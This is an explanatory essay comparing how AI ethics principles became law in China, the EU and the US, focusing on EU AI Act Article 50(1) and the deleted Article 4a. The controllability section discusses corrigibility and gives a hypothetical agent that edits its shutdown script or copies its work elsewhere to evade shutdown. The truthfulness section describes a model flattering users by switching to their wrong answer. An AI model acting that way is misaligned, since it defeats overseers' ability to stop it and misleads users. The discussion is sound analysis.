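# How AI ethics words change meaning when they become law in China, the EU and the United States

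## The ethics documents, and what safety researchers mean by the same words

AI ethics guidelines are published principles for building and using artificial intelligence, with no penalty for ignoring them. Governments, companies and international bodies issued dozens of them in the late 2010s and early 2020s. They share much of their vocabulary, including "controllable", "transparent", "accurate" or "truthful", and "human-centric". Lawmakers in China, the European Union and the United States have since codified these words, writing them into statutes, regulations, executive orders and procurement rules. Once a word is in a binding text, a company can lose a contract or be fined over its meaning.

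AI safety researchers, who study how to keep capable AI systems from doing serious harm, also use these words, or similar technical terms, to mean properties of a system that an experiment could in principle detect. A legal drafter who borrows a word from an ethics guideline may sharpen it by defining the property so that one can show whether a given system has it. The drafter may also hollow it out, so that a company can comply even if its system lacks the property. A third possibility is substitution, where the drafter keeps the word but uses it for a different property.

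### The voluntary documents

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, convened a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members, about half of them from industry. Smuha (2025) explains in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Commission wanted guidelines instead of new law because the EU's privacy statute, the General Data Protection Regulation, had only just taken effect, and companies were warning that more regulation would push Europe further behind. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) drew more than 500 comments. On 8 April 2019 the group presented the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), with seven requirements that developers could adopt or not. Two months later the group recommended making the guidelines mandatory for AI in the public sector, which suggests its members doubted that voluntary guidelines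 were enough.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 as part of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. G20 leaders welcomed a version of the principles a month later. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and 2024, so some of its current wording is newer than the laws that borrowed from it.

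China's ethics documents came from a national committee of experts on AI governance. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, gives the eight Governance Principles that the committee issued on 17 June 2019. Zhang (2019), in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, a China Daily report of the same day, presented them as a framework for lawmakers as well as scientists. In September 2021, the committee issued Ethical Norms in 25 articles. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, comes with a note that the Norms contain no enforcement procedure or punishment. However, Article 24 lets government departments write more specific norms and measures based on them, according to the full text in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial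 Intelligence* (2021), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

The two American documents came later. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services, but states in a long disclaimer that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations. The framework's web page describes it as "intended for voluntary use" and states that a revision is in progress.

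### Controllable

The Chinese texts emphasize control the most. One of the 2019 principles is headed "Secure/safe and controllable", but the committee asked only that AI systems "continuously improve" their controllability, as DigiChina translates it, and "gradually" become auditable and traceable. By 2021 the same committee was much more definite. In CSET's translation, people have the right to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time and "to terminate AI system operations at any time", and AI is to be "always under human control".

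The AGORA translation has "suspend" where CSET's has "terminate", and "meaningful human control" where CSET's has "human control". The first difference matters because a suspended system can be restarted. The second matters because diplomats and campaigners in the debate over autonomous weapons adopted the word "meaningful" to rule out a human who merely presses "approve".

The EU group preferred the phrase "human agency and oversight". The European Commission lists three arrangements for it. A human in the loop can intervene in each decision, a human on the loop monitors the running system and can step in, and a human in command decides when and whether to use the system. In 2024 the OECD added a clause to its 2019 text saying that people should be able, "as appropriate", to override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*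 mentions the ability to shut down or modify a system that deviates from its intended function as one of several practical approaches to safety.

The Blueprint differs from the other documents. It allows for taking an unsafe system out of use, but the right it gives individuals is to opt out, "where appropriate", and deal with a person instead. Someone who opts out of an automated benefits decision gets a human caseworker, while the software continues to process everyone else's claims. The documents therefore disagree about who can switch a system off, and about whether the power they provide is to switch it off or only to opt out.

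All of them describe what people may do to a system. Safety researchers worry about what the system does in response. The standard starting point is *Corrigibility* (2015) by Nate Soares and colleagues, who call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, although a rational agent has reasons by default to resist. An agent that earns its score by finishing a task earns less if someone switches it off. Soares and colleagues asked four things of a corrigible agent:

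- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Getting all of this at once turned out to be hard even on paper. Suppose an agent maximises a normal utility U_N as long as nobody presses a shutdown button, and a utility U_S, which rewards shutting down, once somebody does. If it expects more from U_N, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If it expects more from U_S, it gains by getting someone to press it. One proposed repair adds a correction term to the second case:

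U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + θ if somebody does, where θ = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

The agent now expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by interfering. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working or ensuring that the programs it builds obey it. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their conditions. Engineers can also control a system from outside, with permissions and containment that hold whether or not it cooperates. "Controllable" in the technical sense covers both approaches. It means that people can correct, restrict or stop a capable system while it is pursuing a goal.

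An agent working on a long programming task might find that a shutdown script, which it has the access to edit, will run before the task is done. The agent is controllable in that situation if it leaves the script alone and nothing it started continues after the shutdown. If it edits the script, or first copies the remaining work to another machine, it is not controllable, whatever formal rights its user has.

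### Transparent

All the documents call for transparency, which mostly means one group of people giving information to another. Under the OECD text, developers and operators should tell people that they are dealing with AI, describe its capabilities and limitations and, "where feasible and useful", explain the factors or logic behind an output. The European Commission's summary applies the word to business models too. The 2021 Norms require suppliers to tell users clearly that a product contains AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy went furthest on individual decisions. It said people should know "how and why" a system reached an outcome that affects them, and that the explanation should be "technically valid", which would be a demanding requirement if anyone enforced it.

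In NIST's framework, transparency covers "what happened" in a system, explainability covers "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why", meaning what the output signifies for the system's purpose and for the user. Safety researchers use "interpretability" for the study of a model's internal workings and how they produce its behaviour, which NIST puts under explainability.

Computer scientists do not agree on these terms either. *Explainable AI* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that some authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, while others use "interpretable" for models that people can understand by design and "explainable" for methods that make an opaque model's results understandable. The survey adds that a system can be transparent without being interpretable. For example, a company could publish its data sources,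 training procedure and every number in the model without anyone being able to say why the model turned down a particular loan application.

LIME, a common method in that survey, approximates an opaque model near a single prediction. It makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. This produces a ranked list of factors, which may be useful, but the method doesn't examine the model's internals. Interpretability researchers search those internals for patterns of activity that represent a concept, change those patterns, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text as another kind of evidence, which is useful to the extent that the answer depends on it.

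Suppose a model that screens job applications rejects a candidate and gives too little experience as the reason. Testers can resubmit the application with more years of experience, then with a different postcode. If experience changes the result and the postcode does not, the explanation has passed a first check, and inspecting the model's internals can strengthen the case. If the added experience makes no difference but the postcode reverses the decision, the model lacks the property, however readable its explanation and however complete its documentation.

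### Truthful

"Truthful" has the least precedent of the four words. None of the documents lists truthfulness among its headline principles. They do mention accuracy, mostly in passing. The EU group wanted systems to be "accurate, reliable and reproducible", under the heading of robustness, and the 2021 Norms call for accurate data. The 2024 revision of the OECD text added references to misinformation and "information integrity", which concern how claims spread through a society more than any one model's statements.

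NIST, following an international standard, defines accuracy as the closeness of results "to the true values or the values accepted as being true". The second half of that phrase is harmless for a thermometer, but when a chatbot answers questions about history or politics, someone has to decide which answers are accepted as true.

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) draws the distinctions that safety researchers use. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest system avoids stating what it does not believe or, more cautiously, what it does not internally represent as true. An honest model trained on bad data can therefore state falsehoods it believes, and a dishonest one can state something true by accident while representing it as false. Accuracy differs from both because it measures agreement with a chosen reference, so a model can match a mistaken answer key perfectly.

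Evans and colleagues favoured truthfulness as the public standard because an outsider can check a statement against the facts, whereas judging honesty requires access to what the model represents internally. They proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of its day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They also recognised that political interests could capture the institution that judges what is false and use it for censorship and propaganda.

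The difference in behaviour appears when a user asks a model the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once after stating a firm belief in the wrong answer. A truthful model gives the correct answer both times, or admits that it does not know. A model that answers correctly the first time and then agrees with the user fails, even though it would get full marks on an accuracy test made up of neutral questions. The switch also suggests dishonesty but does not prove it, because the user's remark may have changed what the model represents as true. Determining whether it did requires evidence from inside the model.

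### Human-centric

"Human-centred" is the warmest of these words and the hardest to test. The High-Level Expert Group on AI explained it in its draft by a goal, increasing human well-being. The OECD text places "human-centred values" beside the rule of law, human rights and democracy, and also lists dignity, individual autonomy and labour rights. The Chinese Norms use the phrase 以人为本, which CSET translates as "people-centered". The same clause includes respect for human rights, but it also tells developers to prioritize the public interest and comply with "national or regional ethics". The Blueprint doesn't use the word in its five principles and addresses the reader as "you", a person with rights that a system might violate.

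A system can put an individual's rights or the public interest first, and the two eventually conflict. The documents leave the conflict for others to settle, except in the Chinese case, where they lean towards the public interest.

The nearest technical idea is alignment. A system is aligned with someone if it pursues what that person intends or, on more demanding definitions, what is actually good for them. Researchers have to specify two things before the word has a definite meaning. The first is whose intent or interests count, which could be those of the user, the company deploying the system, the developer, or everyone the system affects. A model perfectly aligned with the company deploying it can do great harm to its users. The second is whether the system should act on a person's instructions, intentions or long-term interests, which often differ.

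Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI assistant for the cheapest fund that meets their needs, but the bank earns more when customers choose an expensive one. An assistant that names the cheapest fund is human-centric towards the customer. One that steers the customer to the expensive fund is still doing what some humans want, because the people who run the bank are human too. The test works only because it first specifies that the customer is the human who counts. If a legal text uses "human-centric" without specifying this, there is no way to test whether an assistant meets the description.

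### What makes a text binding

International lawyers class documents such as the OECD's as soft law. In the conventional picture, which Burri describes in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, soft law gives guidance but does not technically bind. The OECD's Decisions bind member countries, while its Recommendations are political commitments that governments will do their best to honour. Burri argues that AI ethics has nonetheless seeped into domestic law and sidelined international law in the process. Its force in domestic law depends on the kind of instrument that incorporates it.

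An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without the need for a national statute. Its articles set out duties and rights, and the recitals before them give the legislators' reasons. Judges use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital alone creates no duty. In *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act, the legislators restate the expert group's seven principles as "non-binding ethical principles" and encourage companies and standards bodies to take them into account.

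In China, statutes from the national legislature rank highest, followed by the regulations of the State Council, the central government. Ministries and agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China issue departmental rules, often titled "measures", which rank below both. Measures bind companies, but on their own can impose only modest penalties, chiefly warnings and capped fines. An agency has to rely on a statute for anything heavier. Technical standards are either mandatory or recommended. A recommended standard has no force of its own, but gains some when a rule or contract refers to it, or when officials use it as the checklist for an approval.

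American law is more scattered. A state statute binds the companies within its scope, and the state's attorney general usually enforces it. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It affects private companies indirectly, when an agency acts on it under powers Congress has already granted or writes its terms into a purchasing contract. An agency's policy statement is weaker still. In it, the agency explains how it intends to interpret and use its existing powers, and a company that disregards the statement breaks the law only if it also violates the underlying statute.

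## How a principle is turned into a legal duty

In any kind of instrument, drafters who turn an ethical principle into a rule must decide six things: where in the text to put the word, whom to bind, what triggers the duty, how much to require, what counts as proof, and who can punish a breach. Each decision can make the property the word refers to more precise, remove most of its substance, or replace it with another property.

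One small principle, that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, went through all six stages. It appeared under transparency in the EU's 2019 guidelines. In the European Commission's summary, humans "need to be aware that they are interacting with an AI system". In April 2021 the Commission wrote a version of this into Article 52(1) of its proposal for the AI Act. According to European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs, national governments settled their position in December 2022, the European Parliament followed in June 2023, the two sides reached a deal that December, and the final Act came out in July 2024. The duty is Article 50(1) of the final Act and has applied since 2 August 2026.

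Researchers could easily test this property by asking people after a conversation whether they had been talking to a person or a machine, and counting the right answers.

### Where the word stands and whom it binds

Since recitals create no duties, drafters can put a broad definition in a recital and enact a narrower one in the articles. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), a paper for a technology industry association, quotes in full the definition of "transparency" in recital 27 of the AI Act. The definition covers traceability, explainability, making people aware that they are dealing with AI, telling the organisations that use a system what it can and cannot do, and telling affected people about their rights. Of these, Article 50(1) requires only that people be made aware they are dealing with AI. Other articles cover some of the rest, mostly for high-risk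 systems.

The wording also changed. The recital, like the 2019 guidelines, refers to people being "aware". Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current text of the article, which requires providers to design their systems so that people "are informed". A company can inform someone who doesn't notice, for example with a cookie banner that the person closes without reading. The drafters replaced a state of mind with an act by the company, which is defensible because an inspector can check a notice much more easily than what a user has understood.

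The expert group's principle, as the Commission summarises it, leaves open who must make people aware. Article 50(1) assigns this duty to the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) add that the provider stays responsible throughout the system's life, whoever is using it.

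Naming one party makes a duty clearer, because that party has to answer for the result. But it can also make the duty less effective if a different party can cause the harm. For example, a furniture shop might rent a chatbot that is properly labelled as AI, then cover the label with a photo of an employee called Anna. Article 50(1) binds the chatbot's provider, and the shop becomes a provider only if it goes further, for example by retraining the system and running it under its own name. Consumer law on misleading practices might still apply to the shop. Companies that supply only the underlying general-purpose model also fall outside Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to build disclosure into the model.

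### What triggers the duty

If the trigger for a duty is too narrow, a company can escape the duty without changing its system. The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act made an exception where the use of AI was "obvious from the circumstances and the context of use", but didn't specify to whom. The use of AI may be obvious to a software engineer but not to an eight-year-old. Under the final text, it has to be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard from EU consumer law.

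The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, interprets the exception narrowly because it deprives people of transparency. The Commission's July guidance limits the exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI, and it rejects the argument that everybody knows chatbots exist. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game if its nature is obvious to every player. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify if customers may take its replies for a person's, and neither does a robotic pet that closely resembles an animal.

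The legislators tightened the exception but also narrowed the range of systems the duty covers. The proposal covered systems "intended to interact with natural persons", but the Act covers only those intended to interact "directly". If an insurer's AI drafts a reply and a clerk properly reviews it and sends it, the customer gets no notice under Article 50(1). The Commission tries to limit the effect of this change by adding that the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty.

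AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, make the trigger harder to apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends an email for its user. The user knows about the agent, but the recipient may not. Providers often cannot predict such contacts, so the European Commission expects them to design agents that identify themselves as AI whenever they are reasonably likely to encounter a person. It also expects agents to disclose whom they are acting for. This second expectation has no obvious basis in the words of Article 50(1), though the disclosure would be useful to the recipient. A provider could contest it before the EU's Court of Justice, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively.

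### How much the duty demands

Lawmakers worried about factory noise could require owners to keep it below a set level, take reasonable steps to reduce it, or publish measurements. An owner could take reasonable steps, or publish accurate measurements, and still run a deafening factory. A duty to achieve a defined result therefore makes a property such as quietness more precise, while a duty to take measures can remove much of its meaning if the measures need not work. A duty to disclose requires information about the property instead of the property itself.

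Article 50(1) is an easy case because the property concerns what people know, and telling people that they are talking to a machine nearly ensures that they know it. Disclosure would do much less for controllability, since a system that nobody can stop remains uncontrollable even if the company discloses this.

Even for chatbots, people can receive a notice without taking it in. The European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first exchange enough in most cases, with reminders in riskier ones such as AI companions, health advice and conversations with children. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) discusses the label "This is A.I." on Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters. The label is unobtrusive, perhaps so that users who want to stay immersed can do so while the company technically meets its transparency requirements. The paper argues that models should also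 clearly admit to being AI whenever a user asks. A tester could check this by asking "Are you human?" in hundreds of ways, including during role-play. The Commission's guidance contains a similar demand, but Article 50(1) does not mention users' questions.

According to the recitals, the notice is meant to let people calibrate their trust, but knowing that they are talking to a machine may not be enough. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw a card and a banner modelled on Article 50(1), with the Commission's badge for AI-generated content. Another group was also told that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and which position it would argue for, and could read those instructions in full. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. Article 50(1) doesn't require that disclosure,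 so a provider can comply while withholding a fact that helps people resist persuasion, although the Act separately bans some harmful manipulation.

### Proof and punishment

A rule can accept many kinds of proof, from a test of the system to a file of documents. The less directly the proof reflects the system's behaviour, the easier it is for a company to produce it even if the system lacks the required property. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows a technical standard for high-risk systems can be presumed to comply. Article 50(1) provides no such presumption, and the EU's code of practice on transparency covers only the labelling of AI-generated content.

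The article does not prescribe a technique either, but the European Commission lists several that are insufficient when used alone:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a watermark that only software can read
- a generic word such as "assistant"
- a site-wide statement that the website's services use AI
- a technical remark that the system uses LLMs (large language models)

An inspector can check for all of these by opening the chat window, which is much easier than finding out what users understood.

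*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes how one company documented its compliance with disclosure rules. Auditors found that a chatbot already had three disclosures: a name that alluded to a famous chatbot, a common AI icon, and an opening message warning that AI can make mistakes. The compliance work consisted of recording these in a file. The team discussed using consistent icons for all its AI features but classed this as a possible improvement, not a compliance gap. Under the Commission's later guidance, the company would probably have to rely mainly on the opening message, because users can misread an allusive name or an icon.

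National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, enforce the duty, except where a company builds a chatbot on its own general-purpose model, in which case the Commission's AI Office does. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million faces at most €60,000. The 2021 proposal had set the maximum at €20 million or 4%, so the ceiling for a company with a turnover of €10 billion fell from €400 million to €300 million.

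The word's meaning also depends on who enforces it. An authority used to inspecting toys and machinery will tend to look for a missing label. A consumer agency might look for customers who were misled, and might find some even if the product had a label.

### What the law gained and lost

Between 2019 and 2026, drafters added to the principle a responsible party, a deadline (the start of the first interaction), a standard for deciding what is obvious, and a fine. These additions made the principle more precise in the sense that people can now show whether a given system complies. For example, anyone can open a chatbot and show that a notice is missing.

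Under the 2019 principle, people had to be aware that they were interacting with an AI system and also learn its "capabilities and limitations". Article 50(1) omits the second requirement. It also leaves out the full guidelines' statements that AI systems should not represent themselves as human and that people should have the option of dealing with a person where their fundamental rights require it. The Commission has restored part of this in its guidance, for instance by treating human-like representations that may mislead users as inadequate disclosure, but the guidance is not binding and the Commission can withdraw it.

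### Whether law narrows a principle

Scholars disagree about how much is lost in such exchanges. In *The Narrowing of Values*, Moats describes long-term fieldwork with Sonja Trifuljesko at a Finnish AI ethics start-up that was creating a public register of the AI systems used by the cities of Helsinki and Amsterdam. Its staff began with several principles and settled on transparency, which they expected to make the others possible. They then consulted developers, city governments and members of the public to decide what the register should disclose. By the end, transparency meant "merely self-reporting of information". This could have happened without anyone intending it, because the start-up needed all these groups to cooperate and each influenced what the word could mean.

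This narrowing did not depend on a legislature, because the register was not a statute. Anyone who puts a principle into practice has to choose some actions over others, so some narrowing is inevitable, as Moats accepts. On this view, the more useful test is whether complaints from outsiders can widen the word's meaning again.

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory, which she called legal endogeneity, of how narrowing gets into the law itself. She set it out most fully in *Working Law* (2016), a book about employment discrimination. In her account, a statute bans discrimination without specifying how employers must comply. Employers respond with policies, grievance procedures and diversity offices, and compliance professionals spread these from firm to firm. Judges then begin to treat the existence of a grievance procedure as a sign that the employer does not discriminate,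 whether or not the procedure works. The firms' own practices thus come to define what the law requires of them. Edelman and colleagues tested this theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) on a random sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges' deference to such structures had grown over time.

The audit in *Engaged AI Governance* resembles an early stage of that process, because the company measured its duty against what it was already doing. For endogeneity, an authority or a court would also have to accept the file as proof. The Commission's list of inadequate notices makes that harder, although officials consulted the companies covered by the guidance, among others, before writing it.

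On its *AI Act* overview page, the European Commission says the rules aim to foster "trustworthy AI" and then sorts systems into four levels of risk. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU thereby treats "trustworthy" as if it meant "acceptably risky". Experts and companies can judge on the public's behalf whether a risk is acceptable. But trust depends on much else, including what people think of the institution using the system, and citizens may reasonably withhold it from a system that has passed every assessment.

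Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, is more optimistic about defining trustworthiness through requirements. Ferrario treats it as a set of documented commitments on matters such as accuracy, robustness and fairness, and recommends standard reports that auditors can compare over time. In one of Ferrario's own cases, however, a provider keeps retraining a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. Its accuracy stays stable, but clinicians find that its explanations are no longer useful, and some stop trusting it. A report might reveal this problem, but only if somebody had thought to cover explanations as well as accuracy.

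### The case against voluntary principles

In the well-known paper *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt counted at least 84 ethics initiatives and noted that many had principles resembling those of medical ethics. Medicine, however, has a shared aim in the patient's health, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal accountability. A doctor who ignores the principles can lose the right to practise. AI development had no equivalent of these, so agreement on the principles could hide deep disagreement about what to do.

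Other critics went further and accused companies of "ethics washing", which means professing values without building them into products, often to avoid regulation. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) reviews this literature, citing Paul Nemitz, a Commission official, who argued that unenforceable codes cannot resolve conflicts of interest between corporations and the public. Elettra Bietti objected to treating law and ethics as alternatives, and the paper takes the same position because a law needs its own ethical basis. The paper also reports that ten companies and other organisations had formally supported legislation on high-risk AI, which is evidence against the simplest version of the ethics-washing charge.

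The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group (AI HLEG) that wrote the EU's guidelines, called them "ethics washing" in a newspaper article, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces in part. He called "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy, but still considered the guidelines the best in the world. In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, the group had written that the text was not a substitute for regulation and did not aim to deter it. The later adoption of the AI Act supports this claim, but does not settle what individual companies hoped to gain from the guidelines.

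Some direct evidence suggests that a code of ethics changes little on its own. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. Showing some of them the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, made no significant difference to their answers. The participants only answered hypothetical questions, so the study cannot rule out slower effects, such as a guideline that shapes a later law.

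### What evidence would favour each side

Article 50(1) allows a better test, because companies had much the same principle in voluntary form for seven years. If many chatbots first carried a clear AI disclosure around August 2026, and more often in the EU than elsewhere, that would support the critics of unenforced principles. The company in *Engaged AI Governance* is some evidence against them, since its chatbot already carried a disclosure. But that is one company, and it may have designed the chatbot with the coming law in mind.

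Edelman's theory makes other predictions that will take longer to check. Authorities would begin to close complaints based on a company's compliance documents, and judges would treat a notice as clear if it resembled those common in the industry. The Commission plans to review its guidance in light of experience, and the theory predicts that it would revise the guidance to match these practices. If complaints led to a stricter reading of a duty instead, that would count against the theory and show that the narrowing of a duty can be reversed.

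Both sides would also need surveys of users, because the notices could spread without making people any better at telling whether they are talking to a machine. In that case, enforcement would have changed what companies do, as the critics of voluntary ethics expected, without giving people the awareness that the 2019 guidelines called for.

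## Human-centric: a principle that stayed in the preamble

The EU AI Act turned the principle that people should know when they are talking to a machine into an enforceable article. The Act also uses "human-centric", the EU's usual word for its whole approach to AI, in its first article and in several recitals, but no company has to build or prove anything because of it. Between September 2022 and December 2023, members of the European Parliament tried to change that by adding an article of principles covering every AI system.

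### From the guidelines to the 2021 proposal

The expert group behind the 2019 guidelines used "human-centric" in several senses, which Krištofík (2026) collects in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. In one passage, human-centric AI is AI used "in the service of humanity and the common good". In another, the human being has a "unique and inalienable moral status". In a third, design should leave people a "meaningful opportunity for human choice". A tester could check the third sense, for example by seeing whether someone can refuse a system's suggestion and still get what they came for. The first two depend on somebody's view of the common good or of what moral status implies. The guidelines' glossary has the broadest definition, which covers fundamental rights, the natural environment and future generations. The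 EU's Joint Research Centre later chose it as the most useful for policymaking.

In its White Paper on AI of February 2020, the Commission gave "human-centric" a narrower meaning, writing that it could achieve human-centric AI only if people were appropriately involved in high-risk applications. Parliament went further that October. It asked the Commission for a framework of "ethical principles and legal obligations", according to Parltrack, a site that follows Parliament's files, and attached its own draft regulation. Under the heading "Human-centric and human-made artificial intelligence", the draft required full human oversight of high-risk technologies at any time and a way for people to regain control, if necessary by halting them. This was probably the most testable meaning the word ever had in an EU text, but it substituted human control for good treatment of people. A benefits system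 that officials can halt at any moment may still treat claimants badly while it runs.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal made human oversight a separate requirement for high-risk systems. It left "human-centric" to the explanatory memorandum, the non-binding introduction, where the word described the rules on AI more than the AI itself.

### Parliament's Article 4a

The attempt to give the principles legal force began in Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which advised the two committees in charge of the bill. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted its opinion, and the committee approved it by 17 votes to one, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) proposed a new Article 4a, "General principles applicable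 to all AI systems", to promote "a coherent human-centric European approach". The article defined all of the expert group's seven principles except accountability. Under "human agency and oversight", for instance, AI was to be "a tool that serves people" and to work in a way they could appropriately control.

The case for Article 4a was that the Commission's proposal placed most of its duties on high-risk systems and few on the rest. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *EU AI Act proposed amendments by the EU Committee on Legal Affairs*, understood the committee to mean that other systems should still face some limits. But the firm also found the definitions too general to give much guidance, and possibly inconsistent with the rest of the bill. Article 4a included traceability in "transparency", while the rules for high-risk systems put it under record-keeping and left it out of the article on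 transparency. A company could not easily tell whether the principle added anything to the detailed rules.

Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, took up the idea in a weaker form. Their office circulated a version that was not meant to create new obligations but would have to be included in technical standards and guidance, according to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament adopted its position, including this article, in June 2023. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

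The wording addressed to companies became softer at each stage:

- In the committee's draft of 2022, operators "shall respect" the principles.
- In Parliament's position of 2023, which EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal texts, reproduces, they "shall make their best efforts" to follow them.
- In recital 27 of the final EU AI Act, legislators merely encourage them to take the principles into account "as appropriate".

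Article 4a imposed little duty on companies even before it was deleted, and its first version was already weaker than its verb suggested. Under that version, companies with high-risk systems would have complied with the principles by meeting the Act's detailed requirements. For all other systems, the committee "strongly encouraged" companies to apply the principles voluntarily. Parliament's 2023 text added that companies could apply the principles "without creating new obligations under this Regulation".

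Its third paragraph had more substance. It would have required the Commission to include the principles in its requests for technical standards, and the standards bodies to treat them as "outcome-based objectives" for high-risk systems. This could have mattered a good deal, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. The people writing a standard for hiring software might have had to turn "respects human dignity and personal autonomy" into a result, such as a rejected candidate being able to get a person to reconsider. In recital 27, legislators only encourage standards bodies, among others, to take the principles into account.

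### How the article became a recital

The Council, which represents national governments, had no such article in its own position. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note its presidency prepared for the last round of talks, shows that Article 4a was still unsettled on 24 November 2023. The presidency listed twelve political topics for the negotiators, including fines, police use of AI and foundation models, but not Article 4a. It gave no argument against the article, so the governments' objections can only be inferred. They had supported a law that regulates in proportion to risk, and an article addressed to "all operators" fitted badly with that. They may also have wondered how a judge would interpret a duty to use best efforts that created no obligation.

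After the deal that December, the article was gone and its definitions reappeared almost word for word in recital 27, but "shall be developed and used" had become "are developed and used". The legislators attribute the definitions to the expert group, although the phrasing matches the Legal Affairs Committee's draft. They also restored accountability to the list of principles without defining it.

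Parliament's neighbouring Article 4b, on AI literacy, did become part of the Act, as Article 4. The Commission has since proposed to revise it. Its proposal, which Parliament amended in March 2026, describes Article 4 as obliging all providers and deployers to ensure their staff's AI literacy (European Parliament, 2026). An employer can show an inspector its training records, but it is hard to imagine what record would show that a product is human-centric.

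Parliament did get the word "human-centric" into Article 1. The Council's table shows that the clause came from Parliament alone and that the negotiators then put the internal market in front of it. In the final version, the Act's purpose is to make the internal market work better and to spread "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. The clause describes the AI that the EU would like people to adopt, but it doesn't require anyone to make it.

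The principles have one other use, in the voluntary codes of conduct that Article 95 requires the AI Office and member states to encourage. These codes may draw on the 2019 guidelines and should have clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress. If a company signs a code and advertises that it is bound by it, breaking a commitment in the code may count as misleading under EU consumer law, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable. The claim "our AI is human-centric" would almost certainly be too vague to qualify, unlike a promise to answer every appeal within ten days.

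### What a court can do with the word

EU case law limits what recitals can do. In *Nilsson* (1998), a case about Swedish restrictions on cattle breeding, the Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the provisions that follow it.

Recitals can nevertheless decide cases. In *Sturgeon* (2009), a family sought compensation from an airline after arriving about 25 hours late. The articles of the EU regulation on air passengers provided compensation for cancelled flights but not expressly for delayed ones. The Court looked to the recitals, which referred to a high level of protection for passengers and mentioned long delays alongside cancellations. It also relied on equal treatment, since a passenger who arrives a day late suffers much the same whether the flight was delayed or cancelled. It concluded that a delay of three hours or more could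 give a right to compensation, and airlines have paid compensation on that basis ever since.

A purpose clause can also affect how a court interprets the rest of a law. In *Google Spain* (2014), Google argued that EU data protection law did not cover its search engine, because its Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. The Court refused to read the phrase "in the context of the activities" of an establishment narrowly, because the law's objective was to protect people's rights.

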